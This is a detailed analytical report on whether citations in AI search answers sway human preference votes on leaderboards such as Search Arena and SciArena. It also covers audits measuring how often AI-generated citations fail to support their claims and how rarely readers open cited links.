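Human experts checked a subset of the labels, but Miroyan and colleagues don't report how often they agreed with Gemini, though they do report strong agreement on the labels for question types. Even fairly low error rates could matter because supporting citations are probably more common than irrelevant ones. If 75 of 100 pairs were supporting and 25 irrelevant, and Gemini mislabeled 10% of each group, it would label 30 pairs irrelevant, a quarter of which would actually be supporting. If voters gave irrelevant citations no credit, errors at that rate would make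 those citations look about a quarter as valuable as supporting ones, not almost equally valuable.

The votes contain real information and are not just careless guesses. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 comparisons, and leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They would agree 68% of the time if each comparison had a better answer and experts and users each found it independently 80% of the time. With so few comparisons, though, the true rate of agreement could be below 60% or close to 80%. Some disagreement is legitimate, since only the user knows what they wanted from the question.

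Agreement doesn't rule out citation bias either. If both groups lean towards answers with longer reference lists, they will agree more often, not less.

Users most likely cast some of these votes because of the visible citations and the rest because of better coverage. The randomised trust experiments make some effect of the links plausible, but neither those experiments nor these votes show how much of the 0.27 is due to each. Miroyan and colleagues have released the labelled pairs and the analysis code, so it would be easy to add length and the number of claims to the regression.

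### Which sources did voters like?

Miroyan and colleagues also estimated a coefficient for each category of cited website, controlling for the number of citations. Voters tended to favour answers that cited technology sites such as Stack Overflow (0.073), blogs and forums such as Substack and Reddit (0.061), and social media (0.057). They tended to reject answers that cited Wikipedia (−0.071). Each effect is small and, on the same scale as before, would change the chance of winning by less than two percentage points.

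The result for Wikipedia seems odd if voters treat citations as signs of authority, since few sources are better known. Miroyan and colleagues examined rejected answers and suggest two reasons. Wikipedia articles are often long and general, so they may not address the question, and they are a poor source for recent events. In one example, a user asked about sports news. The winning answer cited a news outlet's sports pages and had more recent information than the losing answer, which cited Wikipedia. A voter could have preferred the winning answer without noticing either source.

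That problem affects all the source categories. A system that finds a forum thread about someone's exact laptop fault will cite the forum and also give a more useful answer, so the coefficient for forums reflects both the citation and the better answer.

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed the same platform's data separately. The answers contained more than 366,000 citations, and 9% went to news sources. Neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited news outlets significantly influenced users' preferences. This fits the idea that voters don't look closely at sources. But Yang also found that the systems rarely cited outlets with low credibility, so voters had few chances to vote against answers that cited them.

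### Switching the citations off

Miroyan and colleagues came closest to testing the links directly when they ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on two sites, Search Arena and Text Arena. Text Arena is the ordinary chatbot comparison, where users don't expect an answer to come from the web. On Text Arena, the team turned off the inline citations in the search version's answers "to avoid vote bias", so they evidently expected links to sway people.

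| | Text Arena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent of the version without search | the same model with search | all the search systems |
| Inline citations in search answers | off | on |
| Votes | 544 | 315 |
| Search answer preferred | 143 | 126 |
| Answer without search preferred | 156 | 90 |
| Ties | 245 | 99 |

Excluding ties, search-based answers won 48% of the votes in Text Arena, where they had no citations, and 58% in Search Arena, where they had them. The ten-point difference is not necessarily the effect of the citations.

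The comparison can't support that conclusion, because too much else differed between the two sites. In Search Arena, 61% of a sample of prompts asked for current facts about real events or products, compared with 25% in Text Arena, so searching the web was more useful there. The opposing models were different too, and Search Arena users expected answers from the web. No comparison turned citations on in Text Arena or off in Search Arena, though either would have kept the questions and opposing models the same.

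Miroyan and colleagues report p-values of 0.009 for the search systems' win in Search Arena and 0.244 for the near-tie in Text Arena. The vote counts reproduce those values only with a one-sided test, which checks whether one particular side is ahead. The more usual two-sided test roughly doubles them, to about 0.02 and 0.49, but doesn't change either conclusion.

Voters significantly preferred the search version on the simple factual questions in Text Arena (p = 0.012, or about 0.024 if that test was one-sided too), although its answers showed no citations. Searching must therefore have improved the answers themselves in ways voters noticed. So when a cited answer beats an uncited one on a factual question, part of the reason is that it is a better answer.

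The experiment also puts a rough ceiling on the effect of having any links at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro with search won about 67% of its comparisons in Search Arena, while the version without search won 42% of its non-tied comparisons against a similar set of opponents. Removing the search and the links together lowered the win rate by about 25 percentage points, and that drop also includes the effect of everything the search added to the text.

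### Taking citations out of the rankings

The same regression can produce an adjusted leaderboard. With γ in the model, each system's r estimates how well it would do if both answers had the same number of citations. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies this idea to an automated judge that favours long answers, estimating what the judge would prefer if both answers were equally long.

In the first analysis, controlling for length, citation count and source type lowered the scores of the top six systems and barely changed most of the others. Controlling for citation count alone left several systems tied in rank. In the full dataset, the controls also brought scores closer together, especially among Perplexity's three best systems, so these visible features statistically account for much of the difference between systems from the same company.

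The differences may still have been substantive. Suppose one of two systems searches more widely, so its answers contain more useful facts and more citations. Voters never look at the citations, but they like the facts and choose that system 55% of the time. If citations and facts always rise together, the regression gives the citation count a coefficient of about 0.2 and the two systems equal scores. The adjustment has then removed a 36-point Elo lead that came from more useful facts.

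With Perplexity's sonar-pro, the effects of citation count and answer quality are hard to separate. One version received more web content for each question than the ordinary version and cited more sources. It won 63.9% of its comparisons in the full dataset, against 57.6% for the ordinary version. The extra content may have improved its answers, or the longer reference lists may have impressed people. Controlling for citation count removes part of the lead in either case.

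In the first 7,000 votes, the heavier-reading version won only 48% of its head-to-head comparisons with the ordinary version and 40% of those with Perplexity's basic sonar model, although it cited the most sources of any system. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79 Elo points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash while citing fewer sources. If users do favor answers with more citations, a better answer can easily outweigh that preference.

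LMSYS warned about the same problem with length, which can accompany real but unmeasured quality, and said they hoped to run randomised trials. Miroyan and colleagues add that factual accuracy and coverage may be correlated with citation count. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* could show that its adjustment helped, because it raised the correlation between the automated rankings and human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. That check can't validate a correction for citations here, because the human votes are themselves suspected of bias.

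Miroyan and colleagues compared Search Arena's ranking with an independent measure of accuracy. They gave ten of the systems 500 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. Roughly seven in ten pairs of systems came in the same order in both rankings. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.422.

SimpleQA was too easy to show whether votes depend on accuracy. The systems all scored between 89% and 93%, with margins of error of about 2.5 points, so much of their order was probably luck. But OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-search answered 91.2% of the questions correctly and won only 29.3% of its comparisons on Search Arena, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% correctly and won 66.7%, so voters clearly wanted something besides short correct facts. OpenAI's systems cited the fewest sources, about two per answer, but Gemini's answers were also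 nearly twice as long as most others, and four-fifths of the questions on Search Arena weren't factual lookups.

### Does the public leaderboard adjust for citations?

Arena's search leaderboard doesn't correct for citations by default. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it switched to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model on 26 August 2025 because Arena had noticed that style affects votes differently in search than in ordinary chat and wanted to study those effects first. By late October 2026 the changelog listed no correction for citations.

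Arena does correct for other biases with the same technique. In May 2026 it added two features to the model for several leaderboards, including search, to correct for voters' preference for the answer on the left and for an advantage held by systems from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier part of a conversation. Adding the number of citations would be no harder technically, but its effect would be much harder to correct for than position, because citations may make an answer better and being on the left doesn't.

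Even a small citation effect could change the order of systems on the current leaderboard. By 25 February 2026, the public ranking that grew out of Miroyan and colleagues' work had 247,944 votes on 22 systems, about twenty times as many votes as the original dataset. Only 22 Elo points separated second place from seventh. If the 2025 coefficient still held, a typical lead in citations would add 36 points. But the systems have changed completely since then, and if they now cite about equally often, most of that advantage would cancel out.

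In July 2026 Arena introduced a correction that measures errors directly instead of adjusting for features that might hide them. Search agents check the claims in a random sample of answers against the web, and the system whose claims are more likely to be true wins a second, factual vote. The adjusted ranking gives these factual votes a weight of 25% and people's preferences 75%. Users have to switch it on under "Corrections" in the leaderboard's filters.

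The checks cover more than 700,000 claims from about 40,000 Search Arena comparisons, and 89% of the claims were true. Across systems, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between being preferred and being factual, and called the two signals "largely orthogonal". This is better evidence than the SimpleQA result because the claims come from answers to users' own questions. Some of the mismatch is reasonable, since a system that refuses to answer makes no false claims but gives users little reason to vote for it.

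The factual ranking still doesn't measure whether citations support the answer. Arena's agents look for evidence anywhere on the web and don't check whether the cited page contains the claim. "Harrison was 25" would pass even if the answer cited the page about his garden.

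## Do expert raters respond to citations differently?

Experts probably do judge citations more critically than voters on sites open to anyone. On SciArena, where researchers compare answers about scientific literature, answers with more irrelevant or contradicting citations tended to lose, whereas answers with more irrelevant citations tended to win on Search Arena. Hou and colleagues reanalysed SciArena's votes along with a smaller collection, and found that researchers favoured answers with more varied sources but fewer citations. Expertise may not explain the difference between the two sites, though, because they also differed in their questions and in how they found sources.

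### What the experts saw

Hou and colleagues searched widely for datasets in which people had chosen between two cited answers to the same question, but found only two they could use.

SciArena, the larger study, collected its first votes from 102 researchers in engineering, healthcare, the natural sciences, and the humanities and social sciences. All were graduate students with at least two peer-reviewed papers, and each had an hour's training. When a researcher asked a question, the software searched a database of papers and gave the same 30 extracts to two randomly chosen language models. It then converted both answers to plain text with the same style of citation, such as "(Li et al. 2025a)". The researcher voted for the answer that better met their needs, or for "tie" or "both bad".

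According to Ai2, a research institute that helped build the site, the first release had over 13,000 votes. Hou and colleagues kept the 12,249 with a clear winner and at least one citation in each answer. In a later set of 20,832 votes, 11% were ties or "both bad". At that rate, these could account for nearly all the votes that Hou and colleagues dropped, so answers without citations must have been rare.

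The smaller collection comes from *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 45 PhD students and one postdoctoral researcher. Of these, 31 finished the task, and about half of those were specialists in language processing. A language model, rather than the raters, wrote the questions from published survey articles, and the answers came from GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The raters could choose left, right, "tie" or "both bad", and 169 comparisons were usable. They also scored how fully each answer covered a checklist of points. Across the whole benchmark, about one checklist item in twelve concerns whether the answer cites a particular paper, so these raters had more reason than most to think about citations.

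Raters in both collections could reach the cited sources, but the votes don't show how many of them did.

### Do experts penalise citations that don't support the answer?

SciArena tested this on a random sample of 3,000 votes. It used OpenAI's o4-mini to compare each cited text with what the answer said about it and label the citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. It then merged the last two labels and estimated a coefficient for each kind of citation, much as Miroyan and colleagues did for Search Arena.

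*SciArena* reports a coefficient of +0.155 for supporting citations and −0.154 for irrelevant or contradicting ones. An answer with a typical lead in supporting citations over an otherwise equal answer wins about 54% of the time, while one with a typical lead in irrelevant or contradicting citations wins about 46%. On Search Arena, however, answers with a typical lead in irrelevant citations won 57% of the time.

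Chance is an unlikely explanation. With 3,000 votes, the margin of error on each coefficient would be at least ±0.07, and the margin would have to be more than twice that for either coefficient to be compatible with zero. The opposite signs may also explain why the total number of citations hardly mattered on SciArena, since a longer list can contain more of both kinds and their effects would partly cancel out.

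Whether the researchers were reacting to the citations is less clear. A specialist can reject an answer that misdescribes a paper because the description is wrong, without looking at the source. When the team studied 100 answers that had done badly, conflict with the cited papers was one of five common failings. Merging the labels makes the cause of the penalty harder to identify, since contradictions alone could produce it even if irrelevant citations did no harm.

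An irrelevant citation on SciArena was also usually closer to the topic than a link to a page about George Harrison's garden. The models could cite only the extracts that the search had returned for that question, so even a misplaced citation usually led to a real paper on a related subject. These citations would have looked plausible, so the penalty is more impressive if the researchers really were responding to poor support.

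### Separating variety from number

Hou and colleagues asked a different question: does it matter how an answer spreads its citations across sources? Their measure of citation diversity is Shannon entropy:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. If all six citations in an answer go to one paper, that paper's share is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the diversity is 0. If they go to six different papers, each has a share of 1/6, and the diversity is log₂ 6, or about 2.58.

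| Citations in the answer | Total | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Six to one source | 6 | 0 |
| Five to one source, one to another | 6 | 0.65 |
| Two each to three sources | 6 | 1.58 |
| One each to six sources | 6 | 2.58 |
| Two each to six sources | 12 | 2.58 |

The analysis then runs as follows:

1. Measure each answer's citation diversity, number of citations and length, and how much of its content is missing from the other answer. For SciArena, also measure the average age of the cited papers. For ResearchQA, count mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list.
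2. Subtract answer B's value from answer A's, and express the gap in standard deviations.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the winner from all the gaps at once.
4. Let some numbers vary by group. For SciArena, each language model gets its own general advantage, which can differ by type of question or broad field, and the effects of some features can differ between pairs of models. These adjustments are the "random effects" that give mixed-effects models their name. The method pulls them towards the average when a group has few votes.
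5. Convert each effect into the change in answer A's chance of winning when the gap grows by one standard deviation.

As a check, Hou and colleagues ranked the language models by their estimated advantages. The ranking correlated at 0.92 with SciArena's own leaderboard.

The table gives the human results in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
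| Citation diversity | +1.8 (0.1 to 3.5) | +11.7 (5.3 to 18.0) |
| Number of citations | −3.5 (−5.3 to −1.8) | −6.5 (−12.9 to −0.1) |
| Older cited papers | +0.7 (−0.3 to 1.7) | not measured |
| Mismatched citations | not measured | −10.1 (−17.0 to −3.2) |
| Length | −1.2 (−3.4 to 1.0) | +21.4 (13.9 to 29.0) |
| Content missing from the other answer | +4.2 (1.0 to 7.4) | −0.2 (−8.7 to 8.2) |

Because the regression holds diversity fixed, the preference for fewer citations is mostly a preference against citing the same sources again, as in the last two rows of the diversity table. An answer that adds six citations to six new papers raises both the number of citations and their diversity. Whether that helps or hurts the answer depends on how large a standard deviation is for each measure, so the results don't imply that researchers dislike long reference lists.

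Repeated citations could put raters off by interrupting sentences, especially in SciArena's format, where a string of four authors and dates is much more disruptive than "[1]". Raters might also take repetition as a sign that an answer relies on one paper or pads its sentences. The votes don't show which of these explanations is correct.

### How solid are these results?

Each effect has the same direction in both collections. The preference for diversity is clear in ResearchQA but borderline in SciArena (p = 0.043), and the dislike of extra citations is clear in SciArena but borderline in ResearchQA (p = 0.048).

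Neither regression includes a term for the individual rater. On SciArena, the 102 researchers supplied an average of about 120 of these votes each, so the intervals may be too narrow for the same reason as in the trust experiments. A slightly wider interval would make the SciArena diversity result lose significance.

ResearchQA has a more serious problem, because all 169 comparisons were between the same two systems and the regression doesn't include which system wrote which answer. If raters liked GPT-4.1 mini's clearer explanations, and its answers also cited more varied sources, the regression would attribute some of the effect of clarity to diversity. On SciArena, accounting for each model's general advantage removes much of this bias, which may be one reason the effect of diversity is so much smaller there. Adding a term for the system would show how much of the 11.7 points remains.

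A citation mismatch means that a number in the text has no entry in the reference list, or that the text never cites an entry in the list. In one ResearchQA answer about heat-treated metal coatings, the text cites [1] and [2], but the list has three papers. Raters can spot this without opening the sources, so the penalty for mismatches suggests that they looked at the citations, but not that they read the sources.

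Two limits matter more than these statistical problems. Hou and colleagues kept only pairs in which both answers had citations, so their results don't show whether experts favour a cited answer over an uncited one. They also didn't measure whether the cited papers supported the answers. Six irrelevant papers can be as diverse as six that contain the claims, so an expert who rewarded variety without checking the sources could be misled just as easily as a volunteer who rewarded the number of citations. The 3,000 votes that SciArena's team labelled are more useful as evidence on support.

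### What an expert's overall preference can measure

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested how much overall preferences reveal about the quality of long cited reports. They hired five experts, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree. The experts ranked three reports at a time by their own standards, which took 45 to 50 minutes per set. An automated judge scored the same reports for relevance, coverage and two aspects of citation quality: the share of citations that support their claims, and the share of claims with full support.

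Two experts who judged the same pair agreed only 55% of the time, compared with 82% on SciArena and 84% in ResearchQA. Hwang and colleagues counted it as a disagreement when one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner, which lowers the figure. (They report 82.9% agreement if such cases count as half an agreement, but half credit could raise 55% to at most 77.5%.) They also compared six systems, several close in quality. When they looked only at a strong system and a weak one, agreement rose to 73%.

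The experts' preferences were better for ranking systems than for assessing individual reports. Their ranking of the six systems correlated with the automated ranking at a Kendall's tau of 0.40, which rose to 0.70 without one system whose reports the experts consistently rated lower than the automated judge did. For individual pairs, the correlation was 0.25. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend using overall preferences to compare systems, but assessing citations by asking raters about them directly.

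Still, citation support seemed to affect the experts' choices. Where both experts agreed, the automated score for citation support matched their preference in 59% of pairs, slightly more than the score for coverage (54%). Across all pairs, the rates fell to 42% and 47% respectively, but ties and disagreements lower the match rate for any score.

In a second experiment, experts chose questions close to their own fields and assessed the citations for five to eight claims in each report before ranking it. Their rankings correlated with the supporting-citation score at 0.38, compared with roughly 0.20 when they had ranked reports without first assessing citations. Perhaps raters give support more weight once they have checked it. But the experts also knew these subjects better, and the 0.38 correlation is based on only 60 pairs, far fewer than the 0.20.

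Individual experts also weighed criteria differently. One expert's rankings most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether sources fully supported the claims. Hwang and colleagues had only five experts, and another five could easily differ in other ways. Still, the variation suggests that an average effect such as −3.5 points may combine experts who care a great deal about citations with others who hardly notice them.

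### Why open voters might differ

Part of the conflict comes from the statistics, because the two analyses use largely overlapping votes. In SciArena's own model, which doesn't include diversity, a typical lead in the number of citations is associated with winning about one percentage point more often, compared with 3.5 points less often in Hou and colleagues' model.

Diversity explains only some of the reversal. Hou and colleagues' checks for overlap between features imply that number and diversity correlate at less than 0.71. Leaving diversity out would therefore move the effect of number from −3.5 to about −2.3 at most. The rest must come from other choices, such as controlling for unique content, dropping ties, or measuring the absolute rather than relative difference in citations.

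Statistical method can't fully explain the different results. SciArena used essentially the same method as Search Arena (Miroyan and colleagues) but found a much smaller coefficient for the number of citations (0.039 against 0.209). Another coefficient was negative in SciArena but positive in Search Arena, so something about the sites or their raters must differ.

The shared extracts are the most convincing explanation for why the number of citations affected raters differently. On Search Arena, each system ran its own search, so a long list of citations could mean that it had found more useful material. On SciArena, both models worked from the same 30 extracts, so an extra citation reflected only how the model wrote its answer. Raters could still judge how fully each answer described the papers it cited. In one SciArena comparison, about statistical models of how words gain meanings, Claude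 Opus 4 and o3 both cited the same paper on children's vocabulary. Claude reported the growth pattern, while o3 also explained how the researchers had measured it. SciArena's team found that fuller accounts of cited papers were one of o3's strengths.

Expertise is a plausible explanation for the difference in support. Someone who works in a field may recognise a paper from its author and date and know, without opening it, that it doesn't contain the claim. Access to sources is a less convincing explanation, since Search Arena's voters also had clickable links. Experts may also have different tastes in sources. Four researchers who compared SciArena with commercial search tools found blogs and media articles less trustworthy, whereas Search Arena's voters tended to favour answers that cited blogs and forums.

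The type of question probably matters as well. A third of SciArena's questions asked for an explanation of a concept, and about half asked about the state of a field or its open problems. A good answer to these questions has to describe the literature correctly, so a poorly supported answer is more likely to be a poor one than a poorly supported restaurant recommendation would be.

Finally, Search Arena's voters may be more discerning than they appear. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the citations there, and the same model was the automated judge in Hwang and colleagues' study. When 15 researchers checked 80 claims, they agreed with Gemini 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim. Gemini was more lenient in 85% of the disagreements about whether a claim had full support. If it was similarly lenient on Search Arena, that would add to the labelling errors that may hide a difference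 in how voters respond to good and bad citations.

Showing SciArena's answer pairs to volunteers without research training would change the raters but keep the questions, extracts and format the same. If the volunteers also voted against answers whose citations didn't support them, expertise would explain little of the difference between the two sites.

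## How often do citations fail to support the claim, and do readers notice?

Citations often fail to support their claims, and readers rarely find out. Two teams audited Google's AI Overviews in 2026. One found that 11% of statements were unsupported and the other found about 43%, a difference due largely to how they counted. People open a cited source on only about 1% of visits to a results page with an overview. Favouring cited answers would do little harm if nearly every citation held up, but at these rates it often rewards claims that the cited sources don't support.

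### Precision and recall

Liu and colleagues measured citation quality with two ratios. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations, taken together, fully support. The table shows both ratios for an invented answer about George Harrison, with each sentence counted as one claim.

| Sentence | Where its links lead | Full support? |
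|---|---|---|
| Harrison was born in February 1943. | [1] a page with the date; [2] a page about his garden | yes |
| He was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. | [3] a page with his birth date; [4] a page with the release date | yes, jointly |
| Critics loved the album. | [5] a page about his garden | no |
| He recorded part of it in Bombay. | no link | no |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count as good, so precision is 60%. Neither [3] nor [4] alone proves Harrison's age, but Liu and colleagues count partial support as good when a sentence's citations fully support it together and none does so alone.

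Precision matters more for the citation effect, because a rater can see at a glance that a link is missing but not that it is irrelevant.

### Useful answers with weak citations

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues sent 1,450 queries, ranging from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam, to each of four AI search engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Thirty-four crowd workers then checked the answers against the cited pages. On average, about one citation in four didn't support its sentence (74.5% precision), and nearly half the sentences lacked full support (51.5% recall).

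The workers also rated how helpful and informative each answer was. Bing Chat had the highest precision (89.5%) and the lowest usefulness rating (4.34 out of 5), while YouChat had the lowest precision (63.6%) and the highest rating (4.62). Across the four systems, precision and usefulness correlated at −0.96.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on only four points. Chance alone would produce one at least that strong about 4% of the time, and one at least as strong as the correlation for recall (−0.53) about half the time. The workers also rated usefulness with the citations hidden, so the links can't have swayed them. If the pattern is real, people like something in the text that tends to come with worse citations.

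Liu and colleagues suspect that copying is the cause. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat closely paraphrased two web pages about biological evolution. Both citations fully supported their sentences, but the answer missed the point of the question. YouChat answered the same question with a relevant paragraph that had no citations.

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, tested this idea more directly. For each query, they produced several answers from the same source passages: a list of excerpts, a text made by joining exact quotes, a paraphrase, a condensed summary, and a freer version that added new information. They also tested GPT-4 answers written without sources, with citations added afterwards, and Google's Gemini. Thirty-one crowd workers rated the answers, again judging usefulness without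 citation markers.

People found the text more useful as it moved further from its sources, but less of it was supported. Usefulness ratings were more than 200% higher for the GPT-4 answers than for the list of excerpts. The workers used a scale from 1 to 3, which can't produce a rise above 200%, so the team presumably rescaled the ratings. Only 43.4% of sentences in the GPT-4 answers had full support, compared with 15.0% in Gemini's. The Gemini figure is weak evidence about Gemini today because it describes the "double-check" feature of August and September 2024, which looked for sources after Gemini had written its answer.

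This trade-off could also explain the votes on Search Arena. People who like answers that condense and combine material will tend to choose answers with weaker citations, even if they never look at a link. That would raise the coefficient for irrelevant citations relative to the one for supporting citations.

### How often do citations fail now?

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) is the largest of these audits. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, the researchers sent Google 55,393 trending searches, more than half about sports, and got 7,583 AI Overviews. A language model split the overviews into individual claims and compared each claim with the cited pages.

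Of 98,020 facts, 11.0% lacked support. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the facts, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%. Only 42% of overviews had support for every fact they contained.

The true rate could be lower. Xu and colleagues didn't read cited posts and videos on sites such as YouTube and Reddit, so they may have counted some supported facts as unsupported. If those sources supported every fact they might support, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts were also counted as unsupported only because the cited page had changed before the team read it.

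But the test was also lenient, because Xu and colleagues accepted a fact if any page cited in the overview contained it, and the median overview cited eight pages. A sentence could therefore pass even if the page linked beside it didn't support it.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test to 3,611 health questions in September 2026, checking each statement only against the pages that Google had cited for it. Their software found support for 47.1% of the cited statements they could check. It found support less often than human coders did, and correcting for that raised the estimate to 56.7%, with an interval of 45% to 69%. One unsupported statement, in an overview for a parent whose child had bumped their head, was advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave.

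A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. If we count those as failures and leave out the statements Agnoli and colleagues couldn't check, only about 40% of factual statements had a citation that supported them.

The gap between the two audits is probably due in part to the size of the units they checked. Xu and colleagues checked single facts, while the statements in the health audit averaged about 40 words. If each fact has an 89% chance of support and a statement contains three independent facts, all three will be supported only 70% of the time. Agnoli and colleagues' questions were also longer and more complicated. Health as a topic doesn't explain the gap, because it was Xu and colleagues' best category, with support for 94.8% of facts (from only 74 overviews). Agnoli and colleagues note that the company behind their software found support for 67% of statements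 when it used the software in its own evaluation.

The counting rules in the table differ too much for the figures to be read as a trend. For deep-research reports, the table repeats the range that Onweller and colleagues found for leading models.

| Audit | Answers | What had to have support | Pages that counted | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | four search engines, 2023 | each sentence | those cited for the sentence | 51.5% |
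| Worledge and colleagues | Gemini, 2024 | each sentence | those cited for the sentence | 15.0% |
| Onweller and colleagues | deep-research reports | the claim beside each citation | that one page | 39–77% |
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews, trending searches | each single fact | any page the overview cited | 89.0% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews, health questions | each cited statement | those cited for the statement | 56.7% |

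Some citations fail in a more basic way, because the link is invented or leads to a copy of the article on another site. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism found that AI search tools sometimes made both errors when it gave eight of them excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review, 2025). An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article among the first three results.

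Agnoli and colleagues also tested accuracy by having a language model grade the health overviews against checklists written by physicians. The grades did not correlate with the share of supported statements (correlation 0.01). Overviews without sources scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness, compared with 39.2% for those with sources. But these comparisons are between answers to different questions, so they don't show whether the better-supported of two answers to the same question is usually the better answer.

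### How often do people open the links?

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults for the Pew Research Center in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked a source cited in the overview on just 1% of visits to results pages that had an overview.

This is probably an undercount, because Chapekis and colleagues looked only at the next page each person visited and only at the first three sources in the overview. They also reran the searches in April to see which ones produced an overview, so some people may have seen something different in March. Even if the true rate were five times as high, people would open no source in 95% of visits.

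In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to assess the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. This is closer to a rater's task than looking up a film time, and it gives people more reason to check sources. The students used ChatGPT's links the most, but they hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. Their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5, including for systems with poor sources. Twelve students are too few to estimate these rates precisely, but the hovering rate in Ding and colleagues' larger experiment was even lower, at 9.8% of cited answers.

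Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment had the strongest reason to check the sources, because they had to answer a hard question themselves. When links were available, they opened at least one in 26% of cases. They did so about as often when the answer was right (27%) as when it was wrong (25%).

### When sources help

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to sources made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, with or without an explanation. When the wrong answer came with a paragraph of explanation, links lowered agreement from 82.8% to 76.9%. Those links were all real and relevant, though, and most of the citations in the health audit would probably help readers less.

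Opening the links seems to have helped. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a link got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who ignored the links and 19.5% when there were no links. More careful participants may have been more likely to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference. People who had opened a relevant source still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time.

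In an earlier study of 16 people by Kim and colleagues, one participant had to calculate how many grains of rice would end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and the participant accepted its answer until a source revealed the mistake.

Of the 308 participants in the main experiment, 29 said they had gone against the AI's answer when it had no sources, and one called missing links "a red flag". A rater who thinks that way when labeling preferences will mark down an uncited answer without opening any links.

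In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) put the evidence on the screen so that readers didn't have to click to see it. They asked 80 crowd workers, 16 per group, to judge whether difficult claims were true or false. Some saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, some saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, and some saw both, with citations linking the explanation to the paragraphs. The table gives the share of correct judgments, split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right.

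| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% | – |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Explanation with citations, plus paragraphs | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

A fifth group saw arguments for both sides. The last row is the closest to a cited answer. People who saw the evidence as well as the explanation still followed ChatGPT's wrong verdict 57% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw only the explanation. That improvement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). People who had the paragraphs without ChatGPT's opinion did better, at 54%, though with 16 people per group that difference isn't statistically clear either.

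People were better at catching mistakes they could see in the answer itself. Three of the 12 wrong explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with these three explanations 69.7% of the time and with the other nine 83.3% of the time. Readers can't spot an unsupported citation this way, because they have to open the source to see the mismatch.

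### What does it cost to check?

Liu and colleagues' workers took about four minutes to rate one answer and check its citations. They earned $1.00 for an answer with citations and $0.38 for one without. A preference label compares two answers, so checking both would take about eight minutes and cost $2. Checking all 12,652 votes in the Search Arena dataset would take about 1,700 hours and cost about $25,000. A large company could afford that, but volunteers are unlikely to spend eight minutes on a vote.

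Flat fees also discourage paid raters from checking citations. A worker who gets $1 per comparison earns $30 an hour by spending two minutes on each, but only $7.50 an hour by spending eight. None of these experiments varied the pay, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Longer answers and sources make the problem worse. Workers in Si and colleagues' study had about 1,900 words of Wikipedia to read and took two and a half minutes per claim, even though they didn't have to find or open the sources. At that pace, checking the 13 or so facts in a typical AI Overview would take over half an hour. The study's claims were chosen to be hard, so most facts should be quicker to check, but a deep-research report can contain far more facts.

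Worledge and colleagues timed people as they checked whether citations supported a sentence. Paraphrased sentences took over 40% longer to check than exact quotes, and sentences in GPT-4 answers with added citations took up to three times as long. Those GPT-4 sentences averaged 3.14 citations each, compared with 1.19 in the quoted text. Heavy citing may make an answer look better while making it harder to check. The number of citations doesn't fully explain the extra time, because Gemini gave one citation per cited sentence and its answers still took longer to check than the summaries built from quotes.

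Link format affects whether people start checking sources. On a phone, Google may show no sources until the user taps "Show more". Seven of the nine systems Ouyang and Narechania examined offered a preview when the user pointed at a link, and the students pointed at links more often than they clicked them. But a preview with only a title and web address can't show whether the page supports the claim.

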